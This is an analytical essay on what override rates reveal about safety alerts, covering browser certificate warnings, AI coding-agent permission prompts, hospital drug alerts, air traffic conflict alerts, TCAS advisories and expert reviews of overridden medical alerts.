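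Part of the gap comes from which warnings the researchers could count. Chrome did not let users override certificate errors on certain important sites, such as PayPal. Warnings that users could not override made up 20 percent of certificate warnings in Chrome and 1 percent in Firefox, and the count left them out. If Chrome users would have heeded every one of them, leaving them out would account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

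Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits a second site nine times despite its warnings. This user would override one of two warnings (50 percent) in Firefox and nine of ten (90 percent) in Chrome. The Firefox figure is also weak because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

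Chrome users overrode 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, but only 57.4 percent of warnings about an expired certificate. Chrome showed the type of error in the main text of the warning, while Firefox showed it only in a later window, where it had little effect on what users did. This suggests that at least some Chrome users read the warning.

Of the users who clicked through the warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds. They were fastest with the untrusted-issuer error, which was also the most common. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue, but someone who sees the same harmless error on the same site every morning would also click through quickly.

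Override rates also varied by type of user. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, overrode 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, while those on Windows overrode 8.9 percent. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled users may be more confident or resent the warnings, though they did not measure skill. Google has since redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, so the 2013 rates describe designs that people no longer see.

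### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and later 97 percent. Each prompt covers a single action. The agent also presents plans for upcoming work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of those.

The comparison shows that users do not approve everything the agent proposes. It is weaker evidence that they approve commands without looking at them. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, and there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a command that lists the files in a folder.

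Many users also let the agent skip permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 percent of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is just as broad. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62 percent of users had turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

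A broad rule of this kind is an override given before any command exists. It treats valid and false blocks alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It also removes prompts from the log, which makes the approval rate harder to interpret. Users presumably write such rules for commands they would have approved anyway, and the people most tired of prompts are the most likely to turn them off. Both habits should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts. The rate rose instead, perhaps because the agent now proposes fewer bad commands or because users check less. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the rise could also come from a change in method.

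### Kelley's covariation test

A log of who overrode which rule, and when, contains more information than the override rate alone. The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain behavior by noticing what it varies with. If everybody laughs at a comedian, the comedian is probably funny, but if one man laughs at every comedian, the reason is probably something about him.

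Kelley's test uses three comparisons. *Consensus* is whether other people respond to the same thing in the same way. *Distinctiveness* is whether the person responds differently to other things. *Consistency* is whether the person responds the same way each time. If most doctors override one alert week after week but heed the others, the alert is probably the cause. If one doctor overrides many alerts that colleagues heed, the cause is probably something about that doctor. If a doctor overrides an alert on some days but not on others, the cause is more likely something about the day or the patient.

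Doctors at the two Saudi hospitals overrode nearly all the dose alerts but hardly any of the stop-order alerts, which shows a strong difference between rules. The Linux figures suggest a difference between people. Ancker and colleagues' finding about reminders per visit suggests that circumstances also matter, although they compared clinicians' averages and did not follow each clinician from quiet visits to busy ones.

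### A rule effect, a person effect and a workload effect

A statistical model can make all these comparisons at once. Let *q* be the chance that a particular person overrides a particular block. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because adding to it can never push a probability above 100 percent:

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *kw*.

Here *μ* is the general level of overriding, *a* is the rule effect, which is higher for rules that people override more, and *b* is the person effect. *w* is the workload at that moment, perhaps the number of blocks in the past hour, and *k* is how strongly workload affects overriding. To estimate *a* and *b* separately, the log must include several people who faced the same rules. If each doctor saw only one kind of alert, it would be impossible to tell whether a high override rate came from the doctor or the alert.

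Suppose *μ* is 1, a duplicate-drug alert has a rule effect of 2, and an allergy alert has one of −1. Doctor A has a person effect of zero and Doctor B one of 1.5, and a busy shift adds 1 for either of them. The model then gives these override rates:

| | Duplicate-drug alert | Allergy alert |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, quiet shift | 95% | 50% |
| Doctor A, busy shift | 98% | 73% |
| Doctor B, quiet shift | 99% | 82% |
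| Doctor B, busy shift | over 99% | 92% |

On a quiet shift, the two doctors' override rates differ by about 4 percentage points on the duplicate alert and 32 on the allergy alert, though the person effect is the same in both columns. When nearly everyone overrides an alert, differences between people or shifts barely affect the override rate. A hospital that wants to know whether fatigue or a particular doctor is a problem should therefore look at alerts that doctors usually heed. This may also explain why Bryant and colleagues found so little difference at a 93 percent override rate, and why Ancker and colleagues got clear results for reminders but not for drug alerts.

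Yoo and colleagues fitted part of such a model. Their regression gives odds ratios, the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of an override when the others stay the same. The odds for an allergy alert were 0.54 times those for a duplicate-drug alert, and the odds for faculty were 0.73 times those for residents. The patient's complaint could make a larger difference, as the odds for someone with a cut were 3.4 times those for someone with a fever. The regression has no term for the individual doctor or for workload, so it cannot show whether a few residents account for the residents' higher rate.

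The large effect of the complaint is a reason to interpret *b* cautiously. Doctors see different patients, and a difference between patients can look like a difference between doctors. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* gives an example involving an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers of the ibuprofen family. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. The override rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology, which could suggest that rheumatologists are careless or that they know more about these drugs.

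But the rate was 60 percent for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4 percent for those who had not. Rheumatologists treat long-term joint pain, so many of their patients have probably taken the drugs for years. If the hospital left patients' history out of its model, it would attribute that difference to the specialists. Including the history would let it compare rheumatologists and emergency doctors with similar patients.

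### When everyone overrides a sound rule

Even a perfectly estimated rule effect shows only that people override this rule more than others, not that the rule is wrong. A rule that adds ten minutes to every order will have a high *a* however many patients it protects. Kelley's test would correctly attribute the overrides to the rule, because the rule causes the inconvenience, but this would not show that the danger is not real.

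Most testers approved the dangerous command that Anthropic planted, which makes it an extreme case of high consensus against a valid block. This is a good reason to redesign the approval prompt or ask less often, but no reason to let the agent run the command.

The Saudi log shows the same problem in a milder form. Doctors overrode about 90 percent of alerts about missing height and weight records and about 91 percent of drug allergy alerts, so the two types would have almost the same rule effect. Two clinical pharmacists who examined a small sample judged 84 percent of the height-and-weight overrides appropriate but only 62 percent of the allergy overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, finds wide differences even within one type of alert. For kidney function alerts, override rates ranged from 74 to 97 percent, and reviewers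 considered from 27 to 88 percent of the overrides appropriate.

A high person effect is just as ambiguous, since the doctor who overrides the most may also know the most. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, but also that they have less training in pharmacology and so rely more on the software. If the second explanation is right, physicians override more alerts partly because they know more pharmacology.

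The model also cannot isolate the effect of a cause that never varies. If every ward is short of staff all year, the effect of overwork ends up in *μ*, the general level of overriding, along with everything else the doctors have in common. The same happens when a whole profession has stopped reading a certain kind of alert. A hospital could detect either by comparing its logs with those of a better-staffed hospital, or with its own from before the habit took hold, but only if the software and the way of counting overrides were the same in both.

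## Aviation alerts checked against radar and flight data

Radar records where each aircraft went, so investigators can work out afterwards whether two of them were really about to pass too close. They can also see, to within a few seconds, when an aircraft changed course, and radio recordings show when the controller spoke to the pilot. Investigators can therefore tell whether someone ignored a real danger or a false alarm, which is rarely possible with logs from hospitals and browsers.

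The method's one weakness is that radar shows what happened after people had acted. If a controller turns one aircraft away from another early, the two never come close, and an alert about them can look false. Investigators have to estimate where the aircraft would have gone without the intervention.

### How the alerts work

An air traffic controller's *conflict alert* warns that two aircraft may soon come closer than the rules allow. The software projects both flight paths a short time ahead and calculates the distance between the aircraft. If it is too small, their labels flash on the radar screen, and some systems also sound an alarm. A *minimum safe altitude warning* works in the same way, but for an aircraft that may come too close to the ground or an obstacle such as a tower.

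The further ahead the software looks, the more false alerts it gives. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes two aircraft flying toward the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. The software doesn't use the flight plan, so it raises an alert. Waiting longer would avoid this false alert but leave less time to prevent a real conflict.

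The *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS) works in the cockpit, independently of the controller. It tracks nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "level off". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports that US crews are supposed to comply unless they believe complying would be dangerous or can definitely see the other aircraft.

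Cockpit terrain warnings tell the crew to pull up when the aircraft is too close to the ground. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet, partly to avoid sending an aircraft toward terrain.

### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

After a study of 11 accidents, US accident investigators had "serious concern" about the effectiveness of controllers' alerts, according to a news report, AIN's *NTSB* (2006). One possible explanation was the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who hear many false alerts ignore true ones or respond late.

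Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in radar data on 495 conflict alerts from five centers that handle aircraft flying between airports. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close to each other (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent.

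Centers with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at those centers ignored more of the true alerts or responded to them more slowly.

The share of alerts left unanswered would rise with the share that are false even if every controller behaved the same way. Suppose controllers everywhere leave 10 percent of true alerts and 90 percent of false ones unanswered. They would leave 32 percent of all alerts unanswered at a center where 28 percent are false, and 56 percent at a center where 58 percent are false.

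Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off, so they were evidently watching the traffic rather than waiting for an alert. They relied on alerts more when it was hard to picture how two flight paths would meet, but they complied with those alerts less. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the software needs no substantial change, except perhaps to help with these hard-to-picture conflicts.

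The results are good evidence that controllers can cope when about half of their alerts are false, but weaker evidence that false alerts do no harm. With only five centers to compare, a modest effect would be easy to miss, and every center had too many false alerts to show how controllers respond without them.

### When controllers say nothing

In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, Allendoerfer and colleagues examined radio recordings from around the time of 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. They counted as a response any message to a pilot or another controller that dealt with the situation, including one sent before the alert, and found that many alerts had no response.

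| Alerts with no response | Conflict alerts | Altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Between airports | 62% | 91% |
| Near airports | 44% | 61% |

None of the alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure such as letting aircraft get too close. Counting every unanswered alert as an override would still make these controllers look reckless.

Many of the alerts ended too soon for anyone to act on them. It takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognize an alert and radio the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond. But 31 percent of conflict alerts between airports ended within 12 seconds, and 36 percent of those near airports ended within 15 seconds. Other alerts concerned flights that controllers had already made arrangements for, such as military aircraft training in their own airspace. Flights with this kind of special status accounted for 52 percent of the aircraft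 in conflict alerts between airports, and 85 percent of the aircraft in altitude warnings there.

Of the aircraft in conflict alerts that received a response from controllers, 67 percent received it before the alert. When the first response came after the alert and was an instruction to change course, height or speed, it came a median of 88 seconds later. A log that allowed one minute for a response would record at least half of the controllers who gave these later instructions as having ignored the alert.

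An unanswered alert is therefore an override only if the controller noticed it and chose not to act on it. The controller may instead have already turned the aircraft, as the alert calls for, or never noticed the flashing label. Yoo and colleagues' hospital log did not distinguish between these cases.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. The higher figure combines the 62 percent that controllers did not respond to with two-thirds of the rest, where controllers had acted before the alert. This estimate counts an unanswered alert as useless because nothing went wrong afterwards, but the controller may have been lucky. The absence of errors is also weak evidence against failures as rare as the accidents that worried investigators. The full sample contained 2,053 alerts, and even if one alert in 700 led to an error,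 a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time.

This estimate is compatible with Wickens and colleagues' figure of 45 percent because Wickens and colleagues count only false alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues' count of useless alerts also includes redundant ones, which are true alerts about conflicts the controller is already resolving.

The teams disagree about the remedy. Allendoerfer and colleagues want the FAA to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority, because research in other fields suggests that such alerts dull people's responses. They could not tell from their own data whether this was happening to controllers. Wickens and colleagues tested for it and did not find it, which weakens the case for giving up any warning time to reduce alerts. The FAA team also proposes a snooze button that silences an alert but lets it return if the situation becomes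 more urgent, which would be useful whether or not unnecessary alerts dull controllers' responses.

### A system that was almost always wrong

False alerts can be far more common than they were at the five centers. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three controllers reviewed the alerts and judged only two valid. By that count, 99.4 percent were false, though the paper reports 99.99 percent.

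In 229 of the false alerts, the system had plotted the same aircraft twice, once from radar and once from the position the aircraft broadcast, and then warned of a conflict between the two plots. Another 29 involved no real aircraft. The remaining 55 involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. The researchers blame many of these on controllers who closed a departing flight's record before the flight had left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

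No incident followed any of the alerts. Controllers also had other accurate tools that warned of conflicts earlier, so they did not depend on this one. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73 percent said they analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27 percent said they simply silenced it. Silencing every alert would have been right 313 times out of 315, but two valid alerts are too few to tell whether controllers who do this would notice a real conflict.

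Some air traffic units have switched off their alerts. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), a paper from the international controllers' federation, describes a unit that turned off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the distances used there. One service in South America disabled an alarm that sounded like a ringing telephone and would have gone off all day. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an American facility where somebody had muted the altitude alarm with paper and masking tape. Like the broad permission rules Claude Code users write, each of these changes overrides every future alert.

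### How often pilots follow TCAS

A resolution advisory tells the pilot exactly what to do, so compliance should be easier to measure. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They could score 1,032 of the first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the industry's standard method, pilots were following only 38 percent correctly after eight seconds, and in 34 percent the aircraft was moving opposite to the instruction.

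Most of these "opposite" responses were probably not overrides. The designers of TCAS allow a pilot five seconds to react, and then expect the aircraft's vertical speed to change by about 480 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a level-off alert. Even if the pilot responds exactly as the designers expect, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, and the standard method would score the response as opposite.

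Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. They applied it to 894 advisories.

| Response after eight seconds | Standard method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | counted as too weak | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

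IFATCA repeated the 34 percent figure when it called for better training. The figure is a poor argument for more training, though the training may well be worthwhile.

By either method, at most about a third of pilots correctly followed a TCAS instruction to climb or descend. By the second method, 41 percent responded too weakly to a climb instruction and 24 percent did not respond. Pilots already climbing followed 40 percent of climb instructions, but only 2 of 22 pilots in level flight followed theirs.

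American results vary just as much with the definition of compliance. Kuchar and Drumm, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, studied climb instructions around Boston in 2005 and 2006. They found that 13 percent of pilots reacted within five seconds and reached the intended 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63 percent went in the right direction but reacted later or changed altitude more slowly, and 24 percent went the opposite way. Londner and Moss, also at the laboratory, count a pilot as complying if the aircraft reaches 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. They cite an earlier US study that put compliance at 41 percent for climb instructions and 59 percent for descend instructions.

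### Pilots who can see the other aircraft

Pilots who disregard TCAS often have information that it lacks. Resolution advisories were about ten times as frequent around Boston as around European airports, and Kuchar and Drumm think this is partly because American controllers more often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight. Two aircraft can then approach parallel runways safely while TCAS warns of a collision, because it cannot detect that the pilots see each other.

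Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots did not follow 59 percent of climb instructions. If 51 percent of climb instructions were also false and pilots ignored all of those, they also ignored valid ones amounting to 8 percent of all climb instructions. Pilots would then have disregarded at least one valid climb instruction in six. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of flights.

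In *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, pilots reported not following 15 percent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 percent of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Radar data suggest much lower compliance, but pilots who maneuvered too gently may have believed they were complying. By Michalski and Drozdowski's second method, only 10 percent of pilots did nothing or went the wrong way, which is fairly close to the 15 percent that pilots reported.

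Seeing the other aircraft cannot explain all of the poor compliance. Visual contact should be easiest at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too. Among the closest encounters, pilots who followed a descend instruction cleared the other aircraft by an average of 393 feet vertically, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. These averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively. In a separate review of 90 incidents in which aircraft came too close, EUROCONTROL found that a crew had failed to follow TCAS in two of the seven most serious.

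Flying opposite to a TCAS instruction is more dangerous than doing nothing, because it can bring the aircraft back into the path of another whose crew complied, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS could fail to reverse its instructions then because it was designed on the assumption that pilots were following them. EUROCONTROL proposed that the software check how the aircraft was moving. This would protect people better when a pilot overrides an instruction, and it doesn't require assuming that the instruction was wrong.

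Manufacturers can also work on both the rule and the crew's response. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the remaining ones accurately.

### Landing from an unstable approach

Flight recorder data show that crews comply even less often with a rule about landing. Airlines require an approach to be *stable* by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, with the aircraft on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the crew should *go around*, which means climbing away and trying again. This is a written policy and often no alarm sounds, so a crew that breaks it is not always overriding a block. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, has reported that crews go on to land from about 97 percent of unstable approaches.

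Safety specialists disagree about whether to change the pilots or the policy. The Foundation has estimated that going around could have prevented 83 percent of accidents in which aircraft ran off a runway. That is a reason to train crews to go around and to make sure managers support them when they do. But nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and many pilots consider the criteria unrealistic. The Foundation has therefore also recommended revising the policy, with a lower height at which going around becomes mandatory.

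The 83 percent figure is calculated from accidents, so it leaves out the unstable approaches that ended well and the risks of going around. If 4 percent of approaches are unstable, full compliance would raise go-arounds from unstable approaches from about 1,200 to 40,000 per million approaches. Crews rarely fly go-arounds, and some have lost control during them. A lower decision height would avoid many unnecessary go-arounds, but it would leave crews less time to act, and they might come to treat the new limit as loosely as the old one.

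Airlines could test part of this by using their flight data to compare how often long or hard landings followed two kinds of approach: those unstable at 1,000 feet but stable by 300 feet, and those still unstable at 300 feet. If only the second group often ended in such landings, the case for a lower decision height would be much stronger. The data still could not show what would have happened if the same crews had gone around.

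## Expert review of overridden medical alerts

Hospitals ask experts to judge overrides from patients' records because they have no equivalent of a radar track to show whether a prescription was safe. The experts, usually pharmacists and doctors, first agree on criteria for each type of alert. They read the records for a sample of overrides and label each override appropriate or inappropriate. Often two experts judge the same cases independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

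Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 alert overrides made between July 2016 and April 2017 in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Their criteria included the length of the patient's QT interval before the new drugs, whether the patient had taken a drug before, and any reactions listed in the record. They judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate.

Roughly speaking, an override is appropriate if the block was false and inappropriate if it was valid. This isn't exact, because a false block can still be useful, for instance by reminding the doctor to order a blood test.

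### Differences between alerts

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a US government summary, describes a three-year study of one hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers considered about 60 percent of all overrides appropriate, but the share was 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5 percent for allergy alerts, 26.4 percent for alerts about the patient's age and 2.2 percent for alerts about kidney function. Outpatient results were similarly uneven. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that an average of 53 percent of overrides were appropriate, with 12 percent for kidney alerts and 92 percent for allergy alerts.

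These percentages depend heavily on the software. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers judged 27 percent of kidney alert overrides appropriate in intensive care records from 2009 to 2011 at Brigham and Women's. In 2016 and 2017, after the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system, the figure was 87.5 percent. Much of the increase probably came from the change in alerts rather than from doctors becoming more careful. About half of the later overrides involved potassium or magnesium, and the old software had no active kidney alerts for either.

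The way reviewers sample overrides can also make an overall average misleading. At an academic health center, doctors overrode 95.7 percent of high-priority interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate. The sample included all 193 overrides involving the most severe interactions but only 371 of the 15,125 others. Reviewers judged one of the 193 appropriate, compared with 68.7 percent of the 371. When each group is weighted by its share of all overrides, the proportion judged appropriate rises to about 68 percent.

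### The alerts that doctors accepted

Reviewers who see only overrides can split the override rate into its two parts, *πm* and (1 − *π*)*c*. In the three-year hospital study, doctors overrode 73.3 percent of alerts, and 60 percent of those overridden alerts were false. So about 44 percent of all alerts were false and overridden, and 29 percent were valid and overridden. Nobody reviewed the remaining 27 percent, which doctors accepted.

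If all the accepted alerts were false, *π* was 29 percent, and doctors overrode every valid alert but 62 percent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio *c*/*m* would be about 0.6, so an override would make it *more* likely that the alert was valid. If all the accepted alerts were valid, *π* was 56 percent, doctors overrode 52 percent of the valid alerts and all of the false ones, and the ratio would be about 1.9. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether an override counts for or against the rule.

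A larger sample would not help. Let *F* be the share of all alerts that are false and overridden, *V* the share that are valid and overridden, and *A* the share that doctors accept. Then

*F*/(*F* + *A*) ≤ *c*/*m* ≤ (*V* + *A*)/*V*.

The left side is at most 1 and the right side is at least 1. Unless doctors override every alert, a review of overrides alone can't rule out the possibility that an override provides no evidence about the rule.

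The hospital's figures also cover different sets of alerts. The 73.3 percent figure covers three types. Reviewers approved at least 62 percent of the overrides in each of them, so the overall approval rate of 60 percent must include other types. Calculating the bounds separately for each type avoids this mismatch.

| | Allergy | Interaction | Duplicate drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 81.9% | 68.2% | 51.9% |
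| Overrides judged appropriate | 96.5% | 62.0% | 98.0% |
| Possible *π* | 3–21% | 26–58% | 1–49% |
| Possible *c*/*m* | 0.8–7.3 | 0.6–2.2 | 0.5–47 |

Doctors accepted nearly half of the duplicate-drug alerts, and 98 percent of their overrides were appropriate. If they were also right to accept the alerts they did, nearly half of the alerts caught real duplicates, and the doctors were very good at recognizing the exceptions. A hospital that switched the alert off because of the 98 percent figure could lose one of its better alerts.

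Rare overrides can also be mostly inappropriate. In the intensive care units, doctors overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined to be inappropriate. These may have been lapses with an alert that doctors nearly always heeded.

Reviews of overrides alone are more informative when doctors override almost every alert and reviewers approve very few of those overrides. At the academic health center, doctors overrode 87.3 percent of alerts about the most severe interactions, and reviewers approved only one of those 193 overrides. If the reviewers were right, at least 87 percent of the alerts were valid, and doctors overrode at least 87 percent of the valid ones.

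### Reviewing accepted alerts as well

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 frequently overridden types of alert in a Seoul emergency department. Reviewers there examined 200 cases logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. Fourteen alerts in each group were valid, so a logged override was almost no evidence that the alert was false.

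Counting re-entered orders as overrides, however, moved 155 of the 182 accepted alerts into the other group.

| | Valid alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 15 | 340 |
| Heeded | 13 | 8 |
| Response undecided | 0 | 6 |

On this count, *m* is 54 percent, *c* is about 96 percent and the likelihood ratio is about 1.8. An override raises the probability that an alert was false from 93 to 96 percent. Because there were only 28 valid alerts, *m* could plausibly be from 34 to 73 percent, and the ratio from about 1.3 to 2.8. The sample was also chosen from frequently overridden alerts, so the figures don't describe the whole department.

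A click on "accept" can be just as unreliable. *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, by Poly, Islam and Li, examines software called MedGuard at a Taipei hospital. Its counts by department show that doctors accepted more than 640 alerts but changed the drug after only 72 of them, so the other accepted alerts look more like overrides.

Prescription records can sometimes replace expert judgment. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts, both overridden and accepted, from an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the alerts for patients who had received the drug before, and 98.8 percent for patients with no record of it. An alert can also be false for a patient who has never had the drug, particularly since 90 percent of these alerts concerned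 a different drug from the recorded allergen. But if prescribers were considering earlier tolerance, they should still have accepted noticeably more alerts for patients without it. The researchers suggest that prescribers may have been clicking automatically.

### Frequent and infrequent overriders

If frequent overriders were simply careless, reviewers should find a higher share of mistakes among their overrides. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, tested this with alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, drawn from 36 Massachusetts primary care practices. The 25 most frequent overriders overrode 95 percent of their alerts, compared with 78.9 percent in the comparison group. Reviewers judged 28.4 percent of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6 percent in the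 comparison group.

The two groups' overrides were therefore of about equal quality, but the frequent overriders made more mistakes per alert. About 68 percent of all their alerts were valid ones that they overrode, compared with 54 percent in the other group.

Comparing the groups also narrows the bounds. If both received equally valid alerts, the frequent overriders accepted so few that their figures put *π* between 68 and 73 percent. The likelihood ratio is then between 0.84 and 1.07 for the frequent overriders and between 0.98 and 1.25 for the others, so an override from either group would be almost no evidence about the rule. These ranges are rough because the comparison group had ten people and 95 overrides, and may have had different patients.

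One drug, metformin, did show a difference. Reviewers approved 14 of 26 metformin overrides by physicians who overrode less frequently, but only 11 of 53 by the frequent overriders. For hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, reviewers approved a larger share of the frequent overriders' overrides, though the difference was not significant. Cho and colleagues made many such comparisons, so the metformin result could be due to chance.

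### Harm after an override

If reviewers' criteria identify real danger, patients should be harmed more often after overrides that the reviewers call inappropriate. At Brigham and Women's, two other reviewers, who did not know how the pharmacists had judged the overrides, looked for *adverse drug events* (injuries caused by a medicine). They found 16.5 definite or possible events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and organ failure, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

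This is good evidence that the pharmacists could recognize risky prescriptions, but weaker evidence that the overrides caused the harm. The reviewers considered only 4 of the 56 events definitely due to the drug. Another 36 were lengthened QT intervals, and the study counted any interval above 500 milliseconds as an event even if the patient felt nothing.

The pharmacists' criteria also included the patient's baseline QT interval. Patients with a long baseline interval were probably more likely to have the override judged inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribed. The only life-threatening event involved a patient whose interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient had a cardiac arrest after the override and died a few days later.

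Most of the events probably followed appropriate overrides. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and if the two rates refer to those cases, about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved. Each appropriate override was much less likely to be followed by an event than an inappropriate one, but there were far more of them.

The difference was smaller at the academic health center, where adverse events followed 9.4 percent of inappropriate overrides and 4.3 percent of appropriate ones. These rates are based on 29 events.

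### How far to trust the reviewers

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's *kappa*,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Across the 23 studies in the review of overridden alerts, *κ* ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent. But reviewers often revise their criteria until they agree. Cho and colleagues did so until agreement on 50 trial cases exceeded 90 percent. A high *κ* then shows that the reviewers apply the criteria consistently, not that the criteria are right.

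The Seoul reviewers' *κ* for whether an alert was valid was only 0.47. This looks much worse than it is, because chance agreement is high when nearly every alert is false. If two reviewers each call 7 percent of alerts valid, a *κ* of 0.47 means they agree on about 93 percent of alerts. But they disagree on the other 7 percent, or about 27 alerts, almost as many as the 28 they finally called valid. The estimate of *m* is based on those 28, so it is less certain than its statistical range suggests.

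Review criteria can also assume that the rule is right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 heaviest overriders in the same Massachusetts practices. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the overrides, treating many drug combinations as inappropriate in themselves. One was sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, with tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate, because together they can lower blood pressure sharply. The reviewers judged 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues conclude that doctors were overriding alerts likely to prevent serious injuries, but they did not measure injuries. Because the criteria already treated certain drug pairs as inappropriate, the review could not show that a rule against those pairs was wrong.

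Poly and colleagues judged only 11 of 500 overrides appropriate. Two of the three researchers wrote the criteria and reviewed the overrides, comparing prescriptions with guidelines and a standard drug reference. All three were affiliated with the company behind MedGuard. The low count may be partly right, but reviewers without a stake in the product should repeat the work before anyone relies on the figure.

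Hindsight also complicates review, because reviewers can see what happened after the override and some criteria require them to use that information. Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors had done what they promised when they overrode the alert. Doctors had promised monitoring in 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, but followed through in only 43. If an override is appropriate only when the doctor follows through, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68 to 43 percent. The finding about follow-up is serious, but a doctor who forgets the blood test may still have made a sound decision to prescribe.

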